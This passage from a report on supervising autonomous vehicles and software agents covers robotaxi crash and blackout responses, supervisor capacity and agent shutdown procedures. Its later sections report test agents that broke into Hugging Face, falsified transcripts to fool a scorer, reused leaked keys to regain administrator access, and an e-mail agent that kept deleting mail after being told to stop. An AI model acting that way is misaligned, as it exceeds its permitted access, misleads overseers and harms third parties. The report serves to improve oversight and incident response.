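The software had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its decision to move. After a collision, it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it was allowing for the possibility that the car had hit someone when the car set off again. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them.

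Exponent found no broken hardware and no software faults that could have contributed. The car had behaved as designed, and Cruise released an update that would have kept it stationary. The company recalled 950 driverless systems and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. One accident can't disprove the estimate, but it makes a rate near one per 100 million miles harder to believe.

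### What remote staff could see and do

Cruise's remote staff worked in Scottsdale, Arizona, at desks with three screens each (Fortune, 2024). The car sent them a three-second video of the impact within seconds. They were connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds, while it was still pulling over.

One agent said you could "see and hear the bumps", according to notes that a Cruise employee took about a week later. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one agent declined an interview and the other did not reply.

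The agents had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. If an agent had connected after five seconds and needed two more to understand the scene and send a stop command, the car would already have been slowing down. They could have intervened in time only if the car had waited for them. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move, and that a brief wait after a collision is justified even if it holds up traffic. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis stranded in the street may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move again so soon after stopping.

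The agents could have called for an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. A bystander's call alerted the emergency services about two minutes after the collision. Crews arrived at 9:37 p.m. and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

The rest of the company was slow to learn what the agents knew. Three minutes after the collision, the car sent a 14-second video that did not include the dragging, and Cruise's response team first classed the accident as minor. An engineer worked out from data at the remote centre that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Cruise employees then showed, or tried to show, the full video to regulators without mentioning the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

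### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), and the child got up and walked to the pavement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car stayed in the lane until a person told it where to go.

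This is the order that Koopman recommends, but the decision was much easier than in San Francisco. It was daylight, the impact was slower, and the child had visibly moved away from the car. The collision therefore doesn't show what a Waymo car would do if someone were trapped underneath. The car also could not stay in the lane indefinitely without getting in the way, because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

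### How police and fire crews command a fleet

Police officers and firefighters often know more about an emergency than the car's remote staff, but they usually have to pass their instructions through the company. They can phone its hotline or, if they are beside the car, speak to an agent over the car's voice link. The link worked in the Cruise case. During the San Francisco blackout, city officials found Waymo's responses too slow and in one case waited almost an hour. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said a surge in remote assistance requests had delayed its answers and that it had since given its hotline staff more training.

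If nobody answers, someone has to move the car by hand. People had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times during the blackout, and the city's emergency crews removed at least two of them. City officials said moving the cars was not the crews' job, and Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. Crews will still need a way to move a car themselves, because they can't wait for a tow truck during a fire.

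Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, most of whose requirements for companies apply from July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid that area. The law also requires a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in every car that runs without a driver. Later rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials.

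An exclusion area works well for cars still on their way to a fire, but "leave" may be the wrong command for a car already inside it. If the crews in San Francisco had closed off the junction in this way and the Cruise car had obeyed the command to leave, it would have driven off with the woman underneath. A command to hold a particular car still should therefore override a command to clear the area, at least until someone at the scene cancels the hold.

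EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will oversee robotaxi fleets more closely and require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The underlying law, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires the plan to explain how crews can reach the company's staff, tell whether a car is driving itself and remove it safely from the road. Crews have to read such a plan to benefit from it, whereas California's two-minute limit puts more of the burden on the company, and crews can easily check whether it has complied.

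### The case for stopping by default

Defenders of stopping as the default can point out that the Cruise car's first stop was correct. The additional harm came from moving again, and Cruise's remedy was to keep the car still. After an anomaly, the system's model of its surroundings may be wrong, and any movement relies on the same sensors and software. Slowing down also limits the harm from any further mistake. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 10 mph it has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph.

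Supporters of stopping by default can argue that the exceptions are mostly predictable. Engineers know before a flight that an aircraft needs to keep flying, so they can give it a different fallback. A stopped car that blocks a road usually delays people, while a car that moves with someone underneath can cause irreversible injuries.

This is a strong case on a city street, but it depends on the type of road. Suppose that one collision in 100 leaves a person under or against the car, where moving it would cause a serious injury. If waiting 30 seconds for a remote check leads to an equally serious second crash in one collision in 5,000, moving immediately is 50 times as dangerous as waiting. On a dark motorway, other traffic might hit the waiting car after one collision in 50, which would make waiting twice as dangerous as moving. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate the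 real ones for each type of road and set the default accordingly.

Staying still can also prolong an injury, for example when a car's wheel has come to rest on someone's foot. The default should therefore be to stop and get a person's attention quickly, since stopping is not enough if the car then waits an hour for an answer.

### Choosing between stop, hold, move away and continue

After a machine stops, its software may command it to move again, so keeping it stopped is a separate decision. A supervisor therefore has four choices, each of which depends on different information.

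| Choice | When it is appropriate | What the supervisor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Its movement is the main danger | Whether it will be stable at rest, and for how long |
| Hold | Someone may be under or against it, or crews are working around it | Where everyone is, and what danger is approaching |
| Move away | Its present position is dangerous | Whether anyone is touching it, whether the path is clear, and whether it can move without relying on the faulty part |
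| Continue | Stopping anywhere sooner would be worse | Whether the fault affects what it needs to keep going, and where the next safe place is |

After a collision, the supervisor should first find out whether anyone is touching the vehicle. If the cameras can't show this, the supervisor should assume someone is, and move the vehicle only if staying is clearly more dangerous. Before a collision, the time left usually matters most, which may depend on a drone's remaining charge or the distance to an approaching train.

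The interface needs to show both the impact and what has happened since. The first two videos the Cruise car sent left out the dragging. The agents and everyone they reported to would have known this was not a minor collision if the screen had shown a single line such as "moved 20 feet after impact". The vehicle should also send live views of the ground on every side and indicate clearly when it can't detect what is underneath it.

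A hold should stay in force until someone who can see the scene lifts it. In San Francisco, the fire crew, not the agents in Arizona, knew when it was safe to move the car. If a crew asks for a hold over the voice link, the screen should show who asked for it, and neither the car's software nor another agent should be able to cancel it without checking with that crew.

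## How many anomalies one supervisor can handle

A fire crew can phone remote staff to have a car held still, but this works only if someone answers. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, so many Waymo cars needed help at once that both the cars and the people phoning about them had to wait.

A company can work out how many supervisors it needs from how often its vehicles need help and how long each problem takes to resolve. This works if the problems are independent, because few vehicles then need help at the same time. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can give hundreds of vehicles the same problem within minutes, and a staffing ratio based on ordinary days may be far too low.

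### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of systems one person can supervise "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

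A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. The supervisor can help ten such robots in turn and return to the first just as it needs help again.

The formula can give a worse design a higher fan-out. Slowing a robot down, for example, raises its fan-out because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, even if it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interactions take longer with more robots, because the supervisor has more to remember, and that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way.

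The formula also assumes that supervisors notice every problem immediately and that no two robots need help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT).

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes for attention, fan-out falls from 10 to 4. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

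To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, using one of four displays. On average, queues caused 35 seconds of waiting, and problems the supervisor had not noticed caused 264 seconds. Including these delays lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated display, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds.

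Another display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. People using it focused so much on improving the future schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the supervisor was doing nothing, so they may have misclassified some time spent thinking, though this would not affect the measured length of delays.

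Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) finds that fan-out models are often too optimistic because their variables don't separate the robot's capabilities from the operator's behavior. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) similarly reports that earlier military attempts to give each operator more aircraft had limited success.

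### A queue for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars request help. The companies keep that rate secret, so the rates below are hypothetical. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Agents needed | Result with 70 agents |
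|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 45 agents are free |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | Agents are busy 71% of the time |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 | Nobody is free |
| 4 | 12,000 | 100 | The backlog grows by 3,600 an hour |

At one request per car per hour, each agent could support about 120 cars, and the company might conclude it had too many staff. At four per hour, each agent could support only about 30. The practical limit is probably closer to two requests per hour than 2.8, because Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time.

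The backlog in the last row would not keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. It would level off within about an hour, with 2,100 cars driving and 900, almost a third of the fleet, standing still at any moment. The 2,100 cars would send 8,400 requests an hour, as many as the agents could answer, and each stop would last about six minutes.

The outcome could be worse on a real street, because stationary cars block other cars, which may then need help too. An agent also takes longer to understand a crowded junction than an empty one.

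### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent a human agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

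At first, most of the cars coped. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Answers took longer, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

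The city's dispatch centre also had to wait. It called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. Meanwhile, stopped cars held up the ambulance and fire crews mentioned earlier.

The reason 70 agents could not keep up is not obvious. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed one 30-second answer, 70 agents could have finished the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. Perhaps fewer agents were available, their answers took much longer, the cars sent repeated requests, or the requests arrived in bunches. Agents would also have had to handle requests about blocked roads.

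Poor queue management is another possibility. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wrote that companies in this industry often lack adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, which can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He said this was speculation, as he did not know how Waymo's system worked. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do if the software treats each car separately.

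Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo said it did not immediately cancel trips already under way because it tries to get passengers to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. These are reasons to finish existing trips, but not to accept new ones, since Waymo could have stopped taking bookings without stranding anyone.

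### Vehicles or stoppages?

Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, lists 1,593 "stoppage events" during the blackout. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure almost certainly counts stoppages, not vehicles.

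A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If so, some of the 1,500 stoppages must have been repeat stops by the same cars. The average would be about two per car, though some cars probably had none and others several.

Waymo says more than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the rest by hand. This agrees with the city's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 stoppages. But a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once, so the number of stoppages is a poor measure of the disruption they caused. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

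Even this figure took time to become public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public meeting in January, a Waymo representative refused to tell the state agency how many cars had stalled or give it a timeline, calling both trade secrets.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants dealt with surges like this decades before robotaxis existed. In older control rooms, each alarm needed wiring and space on a panel, so engineers often had to remove one alarm to add another. Digital systems made alarms almost free to add, and installers got into the habit of setting two for each measurement, at 20% and 80% of its range. One failure can push many connected measurements past their limits, causing an "alarm flood".

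In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the ranking did little to help them decide what to deal with first.

The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable long-term average for one operator, and about two as the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, which leaves an operator who does nothing else less than a minute to understand and deal with each alarm.

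Under the standard, engineers should prepare for alarm floods in advance by removing alarms that don't require a response and giving high priority to only about 5% of the rest. Software can suppress alarms from equipment that is switched off, or show which alarm in a group came first. If a pump fails, for example, the screen can show the pump alarm and hide the resulting low-flow and low-pressure alarms beneath it. But a leak could also cause low pressure, so operators need to be able to see the hidden alarms and check whether the pump failure explains them all.

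*Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) attributes alarm floods to alarms that respond to a single value regardless of its context. Smallman and Cook instead propose a small icon that shows when a measurement is above normal and rising, so the operator has more time to investigate before it reaches the alarm limit. For people supervising several military missions, they designed a screen that shows possible causes, such as bad weather, beside each mission's status. The ideas are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment with either design.

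In a refinery, many of the alarms in a flood come from one fault, and the operator may be able to clear them all by fixing it. In San Francisco, by contrast, no robotaxi agent could switch the traffic lights back on, and each waiting car was a separate obstruction. Hiding one car's request behind another's would have made the agent's screen less cluttered, but the car would still have been in the road.

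### Alerts when supervising several robots

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much alerts help a supervisor find the robot that needs attention. Twenty-two people, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, the software made a robot stray from its path. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, the robot either corrected itself or stopped completely. In half the sessions, an orange warning icon appeared beside a straying robot's name in a list.

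The alert icons helped participants more when they had more robots to watch. With six robots, the icons reduced the median number of complete stops in a session from two to none, and participants redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, the icons saved only about one second and made no clear difference to the number of stops. The researchers excluded one participant who chose not to intervene.

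Bahodi and colleagues kept the number of problems the same in every session to avoid creating a queue, so each robot went wrong half as often when there were six as when there were three. Their experiment shows that alerts help people find a problem, but it didn't test whether alerts help people deal with many at once. In the ship experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people did worse when supervising three vessels than one, even though they had only one critical event to handle at a time.

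An alert would probably not have helped Waymo's agents much during the blackout, because the cars had already sent requests for help and the delay came after that.

### Triage and grouping

Triage means dealing first with the cases where waiting does the most harm. It can prevent some of the worst consequences of delay, though it doesn't shorten the queue. In the invented example, each car waits about six minutes. If 20 of the 900 waiting cars are blocking ambulances or fire engines, agents can reach all 20 in well under a minute, and the other cars hardly wait any longer.

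Agents should probably first help cars that are blocking emergency crews or carrying someone in danger, then cars blocking other robotaxis, since moving one may free several. Cars parked at the kerb can wait. Waymo told the city that it has since created a triage system, but did not explain how it ranks requests.

Supervisors have difficulty finding out which cars are urgent. A stationary car may not detect that it is blocking a fire station, and in San Francisco the people who knew about such a blockage were on hold. Dedicated staff should therefore answer calls from emergency crews, and these calls should be able to move a car to the front of the queue.

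Grouping requests by cause can save more work. Instead of several hundred questions about dark traffic lights, a supervisor could see one entry with the number of cars and a map. Grouping also helps with diagnosis. If the cars are all in one district, the cause is probably outside them, but if they are in several cities and have just received the same update, the supervisor should suspect the software. The display must still highlight any car that doesn't fit the pattern, such as one with an injured passenger, because individual cars are easy to overlook in a group.

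### One answer for many cars

Once a supervisor knows the cause that many requests share, one message can answer them. This is the main change Waymo says it has made. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Jain told the hearing the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to ask an agent.

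A mistake in a message to the whole fleet could also affect hundreds of cars, whereas the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin affected only one. The message should therefore include only what is true for every car, such as that the power is out in the district. It shouldn't tell the cars that it is safe to cross, because one junction may be clear while a police officer is directing traffic at the next, as officers did at some junctions during the blackout. Each car still has to judge its own junction and ask for help if it detects something the message doesn't cover.

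Companies can also have their cars send fewer requests in general. Waymo's confirmation checks suited a small fleet, and the company says it is adjusting them to its present size. In the example, cutting requests from four an hour to two would end the backlog without extra staff. But each check removed means the car acts without an agent's confirmation, and a company that removes checks only when agents are overloaded does so when the streets are likely to be most confusing. Before removing a check, a company should look at how often agents' answers have changed what its cars did. If agents nearly always confirm the car's plan at a dark traffic light, the check adds little safety.

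### Reserve staff and parked cars

More staff would help too. At four requests an hour, the company in the example needs 100 agents to keep up, and about 143 to keep them below 70% busy. On a day with one request an hour, there would be work for only 25. Employing the rest just in case would be expensive, so a company might train other employees to help in emergencies. San Francisco's city supervisors pressed Waymo to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency, and people at the hearing also discussed paying companies such as DoorDash to send workers to stalled cars. Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity.

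A large pool of agents shared across cities already provides some reserve, because a blackout in one city leaves cars elsewhere working normally. It gives much less protection against a software fault that affects every city at once. Asking agents to answer faster is a poor substitute for reserve, because they would have to cut their average from 30 seconds to 21, and rushed agents are more likely to give a wrong answer.

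Smith points out that if the blackout had disabled all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. An earthquake might cut off communication just as roads become impassable. The cars therefore need a default behavior that is safe when no remote operator responds. Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably less automated than its maker claims.

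A company can also park some of its cars before its agents fall behind. In the example, the backlog settles with 2,100 cars driving and 900 waiting in traffic. If the company parks 900 cars as soon as requests surge, 2,100 are still driving, but the rest are at the kerb instead of in junctions. It should park somewhat more than 900, since requests never arrive evenly.

The company should decide in advance when to cut back service, rather than rely on a manager to notice the problem on a Saturday evening. For example, it could refuse new bookings once cars wait more than a minute for a supervisor's answer, and send empty cars to park once the wait exceeds three minutes. This would sometimes interrupt service for a surge that was about to pass, but losing some fares is less serious than the risk of acting too late and leaving an ambulance stuck behind the company's cars.

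## Whether these responses work on software agents

A software agent is an AI model with tools that let it run programs, change files, send messages and use online accounts. A driverless taxi company knows how many cars it owns and can send people to move them if its supervisors fall behind, but the supervisor of a software agent may not know how many copies of it are running, or on which computers.

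Agents also act faster than anyone can read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or about one every six seconds.

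The drifting ferry had a single moment after which nobody could prevent the collision. An agent's damage often builds up piece by piece instead. If *n* copies each make *r* harmful changes a second, and the supervisor needs *t* seconds to stop them, then

*harmful changes* = *n* × *r* × *t*.

A hypothetical agent that deletes four e-mails a second would delete 720 in three minutes, and ten copies would delete 7,200. Stopping the agents would prevent further deletions but would not restore the e-mails already deleted. It also would not recall messages the agents had sent or make stolen passwords secure again.

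### Checking an agent's account against the logs

A supervisor can ask an agent what it has done and get a fluent answer within seconds. The answer may be wrong, as with any system that explains itself, so the supervisor needs a record from another source to check it against. For example, a mail provider keeps its own list of deleted messages, and a network gateway records which outside computers an agent contacted.

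Such a log is independent only if the agent can't write to it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their work because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read them, and they found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. An investigator who treated those transcripts as the action log would have missed what the agents actually did.

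A log that lists 300 deleted files doesn't show whether the user wanted them deleted. The reasoning that many models write out before they act can help operators judge this. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs automatic monitors that examine this reasoning together with the model's actions, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor.

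People can no longer read all of this material. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 in computing credits. A supervisor with one agent and one log has a far easier job. The supervisor should still pause the agent before asking it to explain itself, because it may keep working while the supervisor reads.

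### Pausing, correcting and taking over

Pausing stops an agent before its next action and keeps its work so far. The software that connects the model to its tools, often called the harness, can enforce a pause because every action passes through it. A command already running, such as a large deletion, may still finish.

Correcting an agent means sending it a new instruction while it works, such as "leave the invoices alone". The correction may have to wait until the model finishes its current response. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat message. Its *Release notes* (2026) list a way to avoid the wait for one model, on supported connections. Even if a correction arrives quickly, the model may misunderstand it or later lose it.

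A person who takes over a session edits the files or types the commands directly. The harness should pause the agent first so that the person and the agent don't change the same file at once. The locks in NASA's water recycling system were meant to prevent this kind of conflict. When the person hands the session back, the agent has to reread whatever changed, because its plan may depend on the old version.

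The harness can also pause an agent without waiting for a person. If the company's monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. A task started by another company's program stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that program can't handle a task stopping halfway, the interruption will cause another anomaly.

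### An agent that kept deleting e-mail

Users often type pause commands and corrections into the same chat box, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, encountered this problem in February 2026. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, reproduces her posts about it and describes her screenshot.

Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction at that point.

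At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to clear out her old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

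Yue's account omits a reply telling her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. PC Gamer (2026) notes that her screenshots show variations on the word but never the word alone. The magazine also wondered whether the episode was real, since the evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, with no independent log. OpenClaw's developers evidently thought her wording was reasonable, because version 2026.2.24 made "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" work as stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Each phrase still had to be the whole message, so her 6:02 message might have failed even in that version.

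The case is therefore weak evidence that an agent will defy a clear order to stop, but better evidence that safety controls shouldn't depend on conversation. The restriction on deleting was only text that the software could drop, and the stop command worked only for people who knew the right words. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her mailbox, it could have made the same suggestions without being able to delete anything. She also needed a stop button on her phone that acted on the harness.

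The agent later apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but that promise was also text in a conversation, so compaction could remove it too.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise agents in routine use, drawing on sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Users must approve each action by default, but can choose to approve everything automatically.

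| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and has a median length of about 45 seconds. In the first row, new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, about 10. The increase in automatic approval is an average over users with about 750 sessions.

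Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The study doesn't show whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

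Claude Code also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Claude can make these requests without the user spotting a problem, but only if it detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

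Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. Willison agrees that making users click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, and prefers "auto mode", in which software reviews the actions. He says auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

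### Shutting an agent down completely

An emergency procedure for an agent has several parts, because each one leaves something behind.

| Step | What it achieves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| End every process | Stops the agent on that machine | Copies elsewhere, scheduled tasks |
| Revoke credentials | Shuts the agent out of accounts, wherever it runs | Open sessions, keys that can issue new credentials |
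| Isolate machines | Cuts their connections to other computers | Programs running on the machines themselves |
| Preserve evidence | Keeps the logs and altered files for diagnosis | All the damage |
| Restore data | Brings back earlier files and settings | Sent messages, data copied elsewhere |

Closing a chat window may not stop an agent, because the window is often only a view of a process that runs in the background or on a distant server. Even closing the whole program can just postpone the work. In OpenClaw's version of September 2026, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general tasks, skips a scheduled task while its app is closed and runs it when the user reopens the app, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quotes. These features are useful after a flat battery, but someone who closed the program in alarm also has to cancel the tasks.

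Revoking credentials (passwords and access keys) is especially useful when the supervisor can't find every copy of an agent. The supervisor also has to revoke any key that can create new credentials. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how, on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found such a key in files left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

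The order of the steps also matters, because ending a process destroys whatever it held in memory and wiping a machine destroys any logs stored there. Responders can isolate the machine and copy its contents first if the damage is spreading slowly, but if an agent is deleting e-mail every second, they should end it immediately and accept some loss of evidence. Keeping the logs on a separate machine removes much of the conflict between stopping the damage quickly and preserving evidence.

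Restoring data requires a backup that the agent could not alter. Someone also has to decide how far back to go, because restoring an old backup may erase legitimate work along with the agent's changes.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026. METR's investigation did not cover the company's response, so the following account comes from OpenAI.

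| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI observed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders took a compromised internal service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
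| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July because responders had preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. If the responders had deleted the files without preserving them, identifying the source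 of the intrusion might have taken much longer.

Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had already wound down by then, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why so many ended that day. But OpenAI's own network was still in danger. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

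Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They blocked the test from running, cut network connections and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They later identified another version and shut it down on 29 July, so the company that built the models needed more than a week to account for every version.

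OpenAI also paused work that had no part in the attack. It halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before resuming it. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September.

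Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is the most instructive, because the alert worked and the responders correctly traced it to a test, but apparently took that as a reason to let the test continue.

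OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The company claims that its current monitors would have called the security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached this conclusion after learning what the agents had done. Thirty minutes is a long time for agents that post a message every six seconds. The 30-minute rule suits a pause that a person must justify, but the first restriction on the agents' access should be automatic.

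### Article 14 and the case for planned recovery

The EU's AI Act will require a stop control for some of these systems. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, override or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

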